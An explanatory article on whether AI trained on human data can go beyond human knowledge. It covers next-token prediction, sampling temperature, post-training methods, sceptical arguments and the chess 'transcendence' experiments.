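# Whether AI Trained on Human Data Can Discover What Humans Do Not Know

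## What generative models learn from human data

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, code or other material after training on many examples. The best-known systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn first from web pages, books, programs, photographs and other things people made. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained this way can discover something no human knows. The answer affects what scientists can expect from AI, since a tool that only retrieves and rearranges is less useful to a mathematician than one that can solve open problems. It also matters for AI safety, because some of the most serious worries concern systems that become more capable than the people who built them. OpenAI claims in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that this model, its flagship since September 2026, helped solve long-standing open problems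 in mathematics.

### Next-token prediction

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program has the model predict each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

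The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A token predicted with probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. The average of this penalty over the data is the cross-entropy loss. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, illustrate next-word prediction with the phrase "The food was", and a few invented numbers turn it into a worked example. Say the phrase occurs ten times in the training text, followed six times by "delicious", three times by "bland" and once by "expensive". Three possible predictions then have these losses, using natural logarithms:

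| Prediction | delicious | bland | expensive | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets heavily on the favourite | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| Treats all three alike | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Matches the data | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The heavy bet pays off six times in ten and loses more than it gained on the other four. No other set of probabilities gets below 0.90. The general reason is an identity. Write $p^*$ for the true distribution of the next word and $p$ for the model's prediction:

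$$-\sum_w p^*(w)\log p(w) \;=\; H(p^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The term $H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor (0.90 in the example). The model cannot change it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted distribution is from the true one. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two are identical. So, as Saunshi and colleagues show, the loss is lowest only when the model reproduces the distribution of its data.

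When many people wrote the data, the ideal learner reproduces the mixture of their answers rather than any one person's. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) state this formally for $k$ experts who each answer an equal share of the questions. The learner that minimises cross-entropy gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the $k$ experts give it.

Real models only approach this ideal. For any context in a finite body of text, the ideal prediction for a given next token is the number of times that token follows the context, divided by the number of times the context occurs. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared these ratios with the predictions of the Pythia models, an openly documented family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (another word for weights), on a sample balanced by length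 and frequency. The predictions matched the ratios almost perfectly for 20% of the sample. Many of the best matches were boilerplate, such as fragments of code and markup that recur millions of times with the same continuation.

The models' predictions did not always match the corpus counts. One context in the sample, ending in "some pretty serious challenges, like", occurred only once in the corpus, so a model that merely counted continuations would give the recorded one a probability of 1. The largest Pythia model instead spread its prediction about as widely as a choice among 470 equally likely tokens, which is sensible for an open-ended sentence. It had not memorised the passage and was drawing on what it had learned from other text. It has to do this constantly in use, because a string of twenty or more tokens seldom occurs twice even in a huge corpus, and a string that never occurred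 has no recorded frequencies to match. Other mismatches were less benign, because the models fitted some very common contexts badly when many continuations were possible. Izzo tested only contexts from the training text, on models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the experiment does not show how good the predictions are on new text.

Predicting words well also takes more than knowing which words are common. Saunshi and colleagues imagine adding "This movie is" to the end of a film review. The likely next word depends on whether the review is favourable or hostile, so a model that predicts it well must carry information about the reviewer's opinion, although nobody trained it to classify opinions. They prove a version of this for classification tasks that can be rephrased as sentence completion. If a model's loss is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, imperfect prediction contributes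 an error of at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ on such tasks.

### Sampling and temperature

A trained model outputs probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete.

Temperature ($\tau$) controls this draw. The program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. (In practice, it gets the same result by dividing the network's raw scores by $\tau$ before converting them into probabilities.) A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the food example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "delicious" from 60% to 78% and cuts "expensive" from 10% to 2%. At 0.1, "delicious" comes out 999 times in a thousand. A temperature of 2 flattens the three probabilities to 47%, 33% and 19%. Zhang and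 colleagues, who trained models on records of human chess games, ran them at temperatures from 0.001, where the model almost always makes the same move in a given position, up to 1.5.

Changing the temperature affects a model's output but not what it has learned, since its weights stay the same. Even a model that had learned the distribution of its data perfectly therefore need not produce output distributed like human output. At temperature 1, it would write with all the variety of its sources, but near zero it would give the most common continuation every time.

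### Fine-tuning, ratings and verifiers

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers call the work of making it useful post-training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that some now also distinguish a "mid-training" stage.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, often written by people, and train the model to predict the answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives a formula that counts only the answer's tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The model is still learning to imitate, but from a smaller and better-chosen set of examples.

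Training on human ratings teaches a model to produce answers people prefer, rather than to copy human text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that many qualities people want in an answer, such as tone or politeness, have no single correct version for a model to copy. People can still tell which of two answers they prefer, so developers show annotators pairs of answers and record their choices. They use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score preferred answers above rejected ones. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the method as suited to intuitions that people can easily voice but cannot easily write down as rules.

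People may be involved in training only indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for post-training, took prompts from a public collection of human preference data but did not train on the human choices in it. During the run, an existing reward model scored all the answers, with no human raters.

Reinforcement learning can also use a verifier instead of a model of human taste. A verifier is anything that checks an output without relying on the model that made it, such as a proof checker, a test suite, the rules of a game, or an experiment. For example, suppose a model writes eight solutions to a programming exercise and two pass its tests. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The algorithm compares each solution's reward with the group average, 0.25, and adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in the successful solutions become more likely and the steps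 in the failed ones less likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model, gives a practical reason for choosing RLVR over human ratings. Every problem in the training set had an unambiguous check that a program could run, so the developers did not need a reward model, whose errors could have outweighed the useful signal.

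That reward depends only on whether a solution passes the tests, so a solution unlike anything in the training text can still receive full reward. But the attempts come from a pretrained model, and researchers dispute whether RLVR gives the model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. People also usually choose the problems and write the tests, except in self-play, where the system supplies its own opponents or problems.

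The sequence of these stages varies. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, engineers training a model to reason or carry out tasks often skip the human ratings and go straight from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning against a verifier.

### What the leading systems of 2026 train on

For some years, "trained on human data" was a fair short description of a language model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of scaling up pretraining to 2018–2023, when much of the progress from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining. Developers then began applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models.

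The companies' own disclosures show that "trained on human data" no longer fully describes their models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including public web data, material from partner organisations and writing by people, some of them professionals who created examples of office work for training. The text also includes synthetic data, meaning data that a model or a program produced, some of it from three earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it also uses specialised models to generate examples in areas where training data is scarce, such as reasoning and coding. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists a similar mixture for Claude Opus 5: crawled web pages, physical texts that the company acquired, synthetic text, and the prompts and preference data used in reinforcement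 learning. Anthropic also uses crowd workers to choose between answers.

Neither company discloses what share of the data is synthetic, and the summaries omit how much computation goes to each stage of training. Outside research gives only a rough indication. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best division of a computing budget gave reinforcement learning about 20% for models with 50 million parameters and 28% for models with 680 million. Leading systems are far larger, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to them.

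Synthetic data still depends partly on human data, because the models that generated it learned from human text. Generative models start by learning from human data, and their later training also draws on the output of other models and on rewards for their own attempts.

### Three senses of "beyond human knowledge"

People mean different things when they say an AI system might go beyond human knowledge, and evidence that settles the question in one sense may be irrelevant to another.

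Some knowledge is *beyond any one person* but held by several people between them. For example, a patient might have an odd rash and an irregular heartbeat. A dermatologist knows which illnesses cause the rash, a cardiologist knows which ones cause the irregular heartbeat, and only one illness causes both. Someone who knew both specialties could make the diagnosis with no new facts and hardly any reasoning.

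Other knowledge is *implied by the record*, meaning that nobody has it but it follows from what people have written down. The clearest case is an unproved theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. It followed from the accepted principles of mathematics all along, but nobody managed to prove it for three and a half centuries, until Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. Similarly, a few pages of rules determine the outcome of a perfectly played game of chess, but nobody yet knows what that outcome is. Knowledge implied by the record can still be hard to find, and deriving it may take more steps than anyone could carry out.

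Some knowledge *requires new observation* and cannot be derived from existing documents by reasoning alone. For example, the standard theory of particle physics does not fix the mass of the Higgs boson. Earlier measurements had narrowed the range, but physicists had to produce the particle in a collider, as they did by 2012, to learn that its mass is about 125 gigaelectronvolts.

The line between the last two moves as the record grows. Once physicists publish their collision data, the record implies quantities that nobody has yet calculated and that required new observation a year earlier. Many discoveries need both inference from the record and new observation. A chemist may work out from published results that a compound should block a certain enzyme, but nobody knows whether it helps patients until someone runs a trial. How a claim can be checked also depends on which of the two it needs.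 A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, while a prediction about patients can't be checked until their results are in.

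## The argument that such models can only recombine what people know

The suspicion that a machine can give back only what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine had no pretension to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He asked how anyone could be certain that a person's original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He added that machines often surprised him. He thought people who believe a machine cannot surprise them wrongly assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

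Lovelace had in mind a machine that follows explicit instructions. Nobody writes instructions for what a language model should say about chemistry or chess, so the modern objection is about its training data. The best-known slogan for this objection, "stochastic parrots", comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system that stitches pieces of language together according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper concerns other problems, such as bias in training data and the energy used in training, but the phrase became shorthand for the view that these models only repeat.

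### The premises

Spelled out, the modern argument runs roughly like this:

1. A generative model learns only from data that people made.
2. Its outputs are therefore either recombinations of what is in that data or random departures from it.
3. A recombination of what people already know is not new knowledge.
4. A random departure becomes a discovery only if something separates the good departures from the bad ones.
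5. A model that has learned only from human data has nothing to separate them with, except how often people have said similar things.

Conclusion: such a model cannot discover anything that people do not know.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true, but hardly anyone who makes the argument defends all five. Premise 1 no longer describes the leading models, which also learn from synthetic data and from rewards for their own attempts. A defender can limit the argument to the model as it is after pretraining, which is usually the model the argument is about, even when its wording is broader.

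### Whether recombination can produce new knowledge

Heninger (2024), in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, relies on premises 2 and 3, and borrows a notion from linear algebra to state them. The span of a set of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ is everything of the form

$$a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots + a_nv_n$$

where the $a$'s are any numbers. Two arrows that point in different directions on a sheet of paper can reach every point on the sheet in this way, but no combination of them leaves the sheet. Heninger takes the set of all thoughts anyone has had, calls all their possible recombinations its span, and claims that people can enlarge the span while neural networks cannot. As evidence about people, he points out that there was once a world without thoughts. For networks he appeals to their construction. Each layer combines the outputs of the layer before, so the result can only recombine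 the architecture, the training data, the prompt and perhaps some random numbers.

Based on this argument, he would be surprised if, by 2050, an image model trained only on photographs and naturalistic art invented cubism, or if a model trained to prove theorems in Euclidean geometry invented hyperbolic geometry.

The argument from construction has a gap, because the fact that a network combines numbers does not imply that its output is a combination of *ideas* from the training data. Every English novel recombines the same few dozen letters and punctuation marks, but that does not mean novelists produce nothing new. Saying that a model can only recombine elements excludes something only once those elements are specified. Heninger encounters this difficulty in chess, where programs advance the h-file pawn in the middlegame more often than grandmasters did, and grandmasters have since learned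 the strategy from them. He classes this as a recombination of chess *moves* that the program found by searching, rather than a new idea about strategy. But he concedes that if every invention could be treated as a search over some larger set of elements, his restriction would exclude little.

Heninger answers that some sets are too large to search. In 1977 Nicaragua opened a school for deaf children, most of whom had only a few hundred signs or gestures for use at home. By 1986 the pupils had created a language with its own grammar. He argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in under a decade by trying out gestures. That seems right, and it is good evidence that people do something cleverer than blind search, but not that a network can't do it too, since, as he says, nobody knows how brains do it.

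People also recombine what they know, and pointing this out is a version of Turing's reply to Lovelace. Heninger accepts that some works of genius are recombinations of earlier things. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), who are also sceptics, grant in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* that language models produce the kind of novelty found in a Wikipedia article, which many editors shape into a text that none of them could have written alone.

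This makes premise 3 false for knowledge that is beyond any one person, which is where the argument is weakest. The diagnosis that took both a dermatologist's and a cardiologist's knowledge is a recombination, but neither specialist had it. A model could be as derivative as the argument claims and still provide that diagnosis.

Premise 3 is also doubtful for knowledge that the record implies. Each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so in a broad enough sense every theorem recombines its axioms. Even Heninger's example of hyperbolic geometry can be read this way. Euclid's geometry assumes that exactly one parallel to a line passes through a point beside it, and hyperbolic geometry changes only that assumption, from exactly one parallel to more than one. The Italian mathematician Giovanni Saccheri derived many of its theorems in 1733 while trying to prove Euclid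 right, then rejected them as contrary to the nature of a straight line. Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published such results as a geometry in its own right about a century later.

### Telling good novelty from bad

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, centres his version of the argument on losses like Saccheri's and relies on premises 4 and 5. In a May 2026 talk called "AI Creativity and Discovery", he told an old researchers' joke about a reviewer who praises a work as novel and good, then adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks the joke fits much of today's generative AI. Good output usually gets its quality from the examples the model learned from, while truly new output departs from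 those examples, which people call hallucination when the question is factual.

Sutton divides discovery into three steps: variation generates different options, evaluation tests them, and selective retention keeps the ones that work. He finds the same steps in biological evolution, the scientific method, planning and reinforcement learning. A model trained only by supervised learning, meaning on examples of the right output, produces plenty of variation because each token is a random draw. But it has no way to test what it has just produced, so it can't select what to keep. Sutton says the novelty "flickers into existence" and is lost if nobody recognises its value.

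The joke's division into good copies and random novelties is too neat. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a reply to the view that language models learn only shallow patterns, cites evidence that small networks trained on modular and binary addition can learn a fully general algorithm. Such a network correctly answers sums that were never in its data, and it does so without luck or an external judge. A sum is a very modest discovery, but it is a counterexample to premise 2, because a model that has learned a method can apply it where no example exists.

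Sutton himself provides the stronger reply, because he exempts systems that add the missing steps. He credits several with true creativity and discovery, including AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose 37th move in one game became famous; AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a program checks; and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The results of each can be tested, since a Go game ends in a win or a loss, a proof passes the checker or fails, and a program runs or crashes. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* concludes that his three steps describe a whole system and not any single part of it. A language model can provide the variation in a system where something else evaluates the results.

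AlphaFold, which is on Sutton's list, does not fit the explanation very well. It predicts the shapes of proteins, and it learned mainly by supervised training on structures that biologists had already measured. It estimates how reliable each prediction is, but no experiment checks the prediction before AlphaFold outputs it. If AlphaFold makes discoveries, supervised learning can sometimes lead to them, at least when the examples are measurements of nature and the model generalises well.

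The exemption covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which has all three steps: the model's attempts are the variation, the verifier evaluates them, and the resulting change in the weights is a form of selective retention. Leading language models go through reinforcement learning before release, and a tool such as Claude Code adds a second round of evaluation in use, because it can run a program, read the error messages and try again. Sutton's criticism therefore applies to a model that has only been pretrained and that answers without checking anything, but it no longer describes how a programmer uses the best systems of 2026.

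Retention is a harder case, because a released model's weights normally stay fixed, so the model does not retain what it works out during use. Sutton wants systems that keep learning throughout their use, and he thinks today's networks are bad at this because new learning tends to overwrite old. This matters less for discovery than it may seem, because a proof that a model wrote survives in a file, just as human discoveries survive in journals and textbooks after the discoverer has died.

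The force of Sutton's version depends on the subject. Where the record already implies the new knowledge, a checker can evaluate candidates without anyone looking at the world, so his argument applies only to a generator working without a checker. Whether that generator will ever produce the right candidate is part of the separate dispute over what reinforcement learning adds. Where the only available check is an experiment, somebody has to carry it out.

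### Beliefs that nobody has tested

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, imagine a language model whose training data stops in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Nearly all of that text puts the Earth at the centre of the universe. It includes Aristotle, Ptolemy's fairly accurate calculations of the planets' motions, and the textbooks that summarised them. Copernicus had published his Sun-centred system in 1543, but it remained a fringe view and the Church had suppressed the book. Felin and Holweg, who study business strategy, hold premise 5 in its purest form, that a model's only guide to the truth is how often its training data repeats a claim. On this view, the 1633 model would describe Galileo as deluded and be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, an eminent astronomer and a popular author on astrology.

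They build a general theory on this. A belief is symmetrical with the data when its strength matches the evidence for it. A *data–belief asymmetry* arises when someone holds a belief that goes beyond the evidence or contradicts it. Psychologists usually treat this as a bias, but Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge depends on it, because a person with such a belief produces new data.

The argument's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, so a machine carrying a person could not fly either. The German aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died from a flight attempt in 1896. In 1903, after another public failure, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years of work. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after that failure. Wilbur Wright had described himself in a letter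 as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The brothers divided flight into three problems (lift, propulsion and steering), built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes, and found that Lilienthal's figures had overstated the lift.

The claim about the 1633 model is mistaken because a model can represent views it would not assert. A model that matches its data gives minority views their share of the probability, as it did "bland" in the food example. Each probability also depends on the text so far, not just on a count over the whole library, so a page that begins by placing the Sun at the centre makes Copernican sentences likely to follow. A capable enough 1633 model could write out Copernicus's case on request. Researchers have since trained models only on old texts, so how such a model behaves can now be tested, at least in part.

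The library of 1633 also contained observations, not just opinions. Galileo had published his telescope observations of Venus, which passes through a full set of phases like the Moon's. Ptolemy's arrangement does not allow this, so a reader who reasoned from the observations, instead of counting the books on each side, could have rejected Ptolemy without leaving the library. The same reader could not have settled whether the Earth moves, because Brahe had proposed a compromise in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, and the phases of Venus fit that just as well. Some of the decisive evidence came much later, such as the first measurement in 1838 of stellar parallax, the tiny yearly shift in a star's position that the Earth's motion causes. In the Galileo example, then, the existing record implied part of the answer, but the rest required new observation.

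Felin and Holweg compare a typical model with Galileo, one of the most exceptional people of his century. Most educated people who had read the same books came to the same conclusion as the imagined model. A post by the Vatican Observatory on the Galileo passage notes that the model's imagined verdict resembles that of the Church, which had called the idea of a moving Earth "foolish and absurd in philosophy".

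"Theory Is All You Need" acknowledges that it uses flight as its example because the stubborn believers turned out to be right, and that nobody can tell in advance which contrarian beliefs are delusions. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines also had data–belief asymmetries, meaning that they believed more than their evidence supported. The Wrights differed from them because they tested their ideas in a wind tunnel. An experimenter probably doesn't need the asymmetry at all. Someone who believes an idea has a one-in-a-hundred chance of working, exactly as the evidence suggests, can still sensibly pay for a cheap test if success would be valuable enough.

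A more recent result also weakens part of their case. Felin and Holweg wrote that language models repeat the words associated with reasoning but do not reason, and they pointed to visual puzzles by the researcher François Chollet as a test of whether a system can solve problems it has not met before. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the puzzles, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the Anthropic model of that name had scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. The model relied on much more than pretraining, so its score doesn't refute a claim about next-token prediction alone, but it does make it hard to maintain that language models as a class can only recite. Felin and Holweg allowed that future systems might acquire the abilities they reserved for people.

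David Silver was a leading researcher at Google DeepMind until he left to found Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*). He makes the same point about untested belief using the example of a flat Earth. A model that learned from people who all thought the Earth was flat would keep repeating their view until it could test it against the world. His remedy is more specific than Felin and Holweg's. In 2025, he and Sutton called for an "Era of Experience" in which systems learn from the consequences of their own actions (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*).

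The force of the flat-Earth example depends on what the flat-Earthers wrote down. If their books mention that the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always round, or that travellers going south see new stars, a good reasoner could use those facts to refute the flat-Earth view. Aristotle argued for a round Earth from observations of this sort. If the books contain nothing of the kind, neither a model nor a human reader could find the refutation by reasoning from them. The argument is strongest in this second case because it doesn't need the disputed claims about recombination. Facts that require new observation are by definition missing from the data.

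### Teapots, rulers and blickets

Yiu and colleagues, psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure the difference. They regard language models as "cultural technologies" like writing, print and libraries, which efficiently pass on what people know. Imitation, they say, generalises within what is already known. For example, someone who has reached a shelf with a short ladder can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf. Innovation goes beyond the known cases and depends on contact with a changing world. Their version of the argument relies on premise 2 and has the merit of making a prediction about behaviour.

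In the innovation part of the experiment, participants had to choose an everyday object to reach a goal without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with compasses but wouldn't help here; a teapot with a round bottom, which they could trace around; and a stove. In the imitation part, they saw the same objects and chose the one that went best with a compass. The expected answer was the ruler. Forty-two children aged 3 to 7 and 30 adults took part. Five language models received the problems as text, at temperature 0. The researchers tested all six orders of the three options because the order sometimes changed the models' answers. Guessing would score about 33%.

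| Participants | Imitation (%) | Innovation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Every model did worse at innovation than at imitation. The lowest score, from text-davinci-003, is the most informative because it was far below chance. This means the model systematically favored the wrong object, as one would expect if it chose by association. Yiu told the Association for Psychological Science, for its article *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, that such systems are best thought of as a new form of library or search engine.

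The results support a weaker conclusion. GPT-4 trailed the children by nine points, which is less than two standard errors of the difference, so the experiment does not clearly separate the two, though it does separate GPT-4 from the adults. The innovation score also rose from 9% with text-davinci-003 to 76% with GPT-4, which OpenAI released only a few months later. Such a fast rise would be unusual if the low scores reflected a fixed limit on what text can teach. All five models are now several generations old. The task is also a mild form of innovation, since people have surely written about tracing around a cup or a plate, and a model could in principle work out the teapot answer from that writing.

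A second line of experiments gets closer to discovery. The researchers used a virtual "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when someone places certain blocks, or combinations of blocks, on it. The machine and the word are both made up, so general knowledge is of little help. Four-year-olds who could play with it freely worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA, and asked the same questions. The models failed to infer the rule. So did two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, even after far more training than any child gets, which suggests that the ability to act on the world is not enough. It is also hard to keep such a problem new to the models, since some of them cited the team's own earlier papers on blickets as the source of their answers.

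The children in this task both chose which blocks to try and drew the right conclusion from the results. The models of 2023 failed to draw the right conclusion even when they were given the evidence, a weakness in reasoning that better training might fix. But reasoning is not enough without trials. Before anyone has tried a new machine, no text contains the answer, and a four-year-old who could only read about other machines would have no advantage over a language model. The model doesn't have to run the trials itself, though. Once someone types in the results of a few, whether it finds the blickets depends on how well it reasons.

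## How a model that only imitates can outperform everyone it imitates

According to the argument from recombination, a model trained only on human data has one guide to quality, which is how often people have produced similar things. Even with only that guide, a model that just copies a group of people can sometimes do a task better than the best of them, which Zhang and colleagues call transcendence. They proved when this can happen and tested the result on records of human chess games.

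### What the theorems prove

Suppose $k$ experts, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, answer questions of some kind, such as what to play in a given chess position. Expert $f_i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. A reward function $r(x,y)$ assigns a value to each answer, and $R(f_i)$ is the reward that the expert earns on average over a set of test questions. The model never sees the rewards. It sees only questions with answers, each from an expert picked at random, and with unlimited data it learns the experts' average:

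$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Transcendence means that the model $\hat f$ earns more than the best expert:

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

At temperature 1 this never happens. Drawing an answer from the average amounts to picking an expert at random and asking that person, so the model's score is the mean of the experts' scores:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

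A model trained to imitate three experts who score 50, 60 and 70 will score 60, their average. This is an example of Proposition 1, which states precisely the common intuition that a copy can't beat the original.

Lowering the temperature breaks the link with the mean. Near zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. Proposition 2 states that this strategy beats the best expert if and only if sampling at every low enough temperature does too. The strategy is in effect a vote among the experts, in which an undecided expert can split their vote between several answers. Zhang and colleagues call it a majority vote, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer.

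For example, say there are seven legal moves in every position, and each expert plays the best one 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. No expert is right more often than 40%, but the best move always gets the most votes, so a model that always takes the most likely move is right every time. Now suppose instead that the experts share a mistake. Half the time they play the same tempting blunder, 30% of the time they play the best move, and the other five moves split the remaining 20%. Lowering the temperature then makes the model worse:

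| Temperature | Best move played, scattered errors | Best move played, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 11% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

So the same setting that removes scattered errors reinforces a common one. A model trained mostly on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe would be in the right-hand column.

Propositions 3 and 4 describe cases where the vote picks the best answer. In Proposition 3, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random instead. Random picks spread evenly over all the answers, so the best answer is still the most common pick even if the expert picks at random nine times in ten. A model can therefore outperform a single teacher, provided the teacher's mistakes are random.

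Proposition 4 concerns specialists, who each answer perfectly in one field and guess in all the others, on a test that covers at least two fields. With ten experts and twenty possible answers, the one who knows contributes 10% to the right answer, and the guesses of the other nine add 4.5% to every answer. The right answer therefore has 14.5% and each wrong one 4.5%, so the low-temperature model is always right, although each expert knows only a tenth of the subject. The result depends mostly on the assumption that experts guess evenly among the answers when they don't know. If two of the nine always gave the same wrong answer, they would outvote the specialist.

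### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site whose records for January to October 2023 hold about a billion games. The three models, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, were each trained on games between players rated no higher than the number in the model's name. New players on Lichess start at 1500, so these were not experts' games. The models learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves. Their training data did not include the rules, pictures of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three strengths of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

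At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above every player they had learned from. They surpassed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass the best players it had learned from.

The improvement came mostly from avoiding occasional blunders. In Stockfish's evaluation of ChessFormer 1000's moves, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions where many moves lose a piece or the game. A weak player may play sensibly for twenty moves and then give away the queen, but different players do this in different positions, so the most common move in a given position is seldom the blunder.

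Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity. They measured how much players' choices varied in positions for which the database recorded more than 100 moves. Choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. On their reading, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who often slips, so removing the slips leaves play at the 1500 level. The same does not hold between 1500 and 2000, presumably because more of a 1500 player's mistakes come from things that none of these players understand.

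This fits the theorems, but the evidence comes from only three datasets, and the measure covers mainly openings and endgames because most middlegame positions occur only once. Players' choices can also vary because several moves are good. The experiment does not rule out that a small model that never sees the board would stop improving near a rating of 1500 whatever games it learns from.

The paper warns that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. For a single answer this follows from the mathematics, since at least one expert must give the model's most probable answer at least as often as the experts do on average. It is less clear whether the same limit applies to long pieces of work. Suppose a derivation has ten steps, and experts take the right step 40% of the time, with their errors scattered. An expert who never checked a step would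 complete it about once in 9,500 attempts, while a low-temperature model would complete it every time. Every step would be familiar to people, but the full derivation could be one that nobody had completed. This requires experts to favour the right step at every stage, including stages nobody has reached before. The theory doesn't cover those new stages, because it assumes that test questions resemble the training questions.

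### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is only one way a model can outdo its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. To study them, they built a knowledge graph, a network that links people, places and other things by facts such as who was born where. They took its structure from a real database but invented the names, so that models could not rely on anything they had read before. They then used simulated experts, each with its own mix of true and false beliefs, to generate paragraphs of simple sentences about this world, and tested how well language models trained on those paragraphs could complete the facts.

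Skill denoising is the voting effect from the chess experiment. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a plausible false belief about each of the others, such as the wrong birth country for a person. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert. The researchers drew every expert's errors independently, which is about as favourable to voting as errors can be, whereas real misconceptions spread from person to person.

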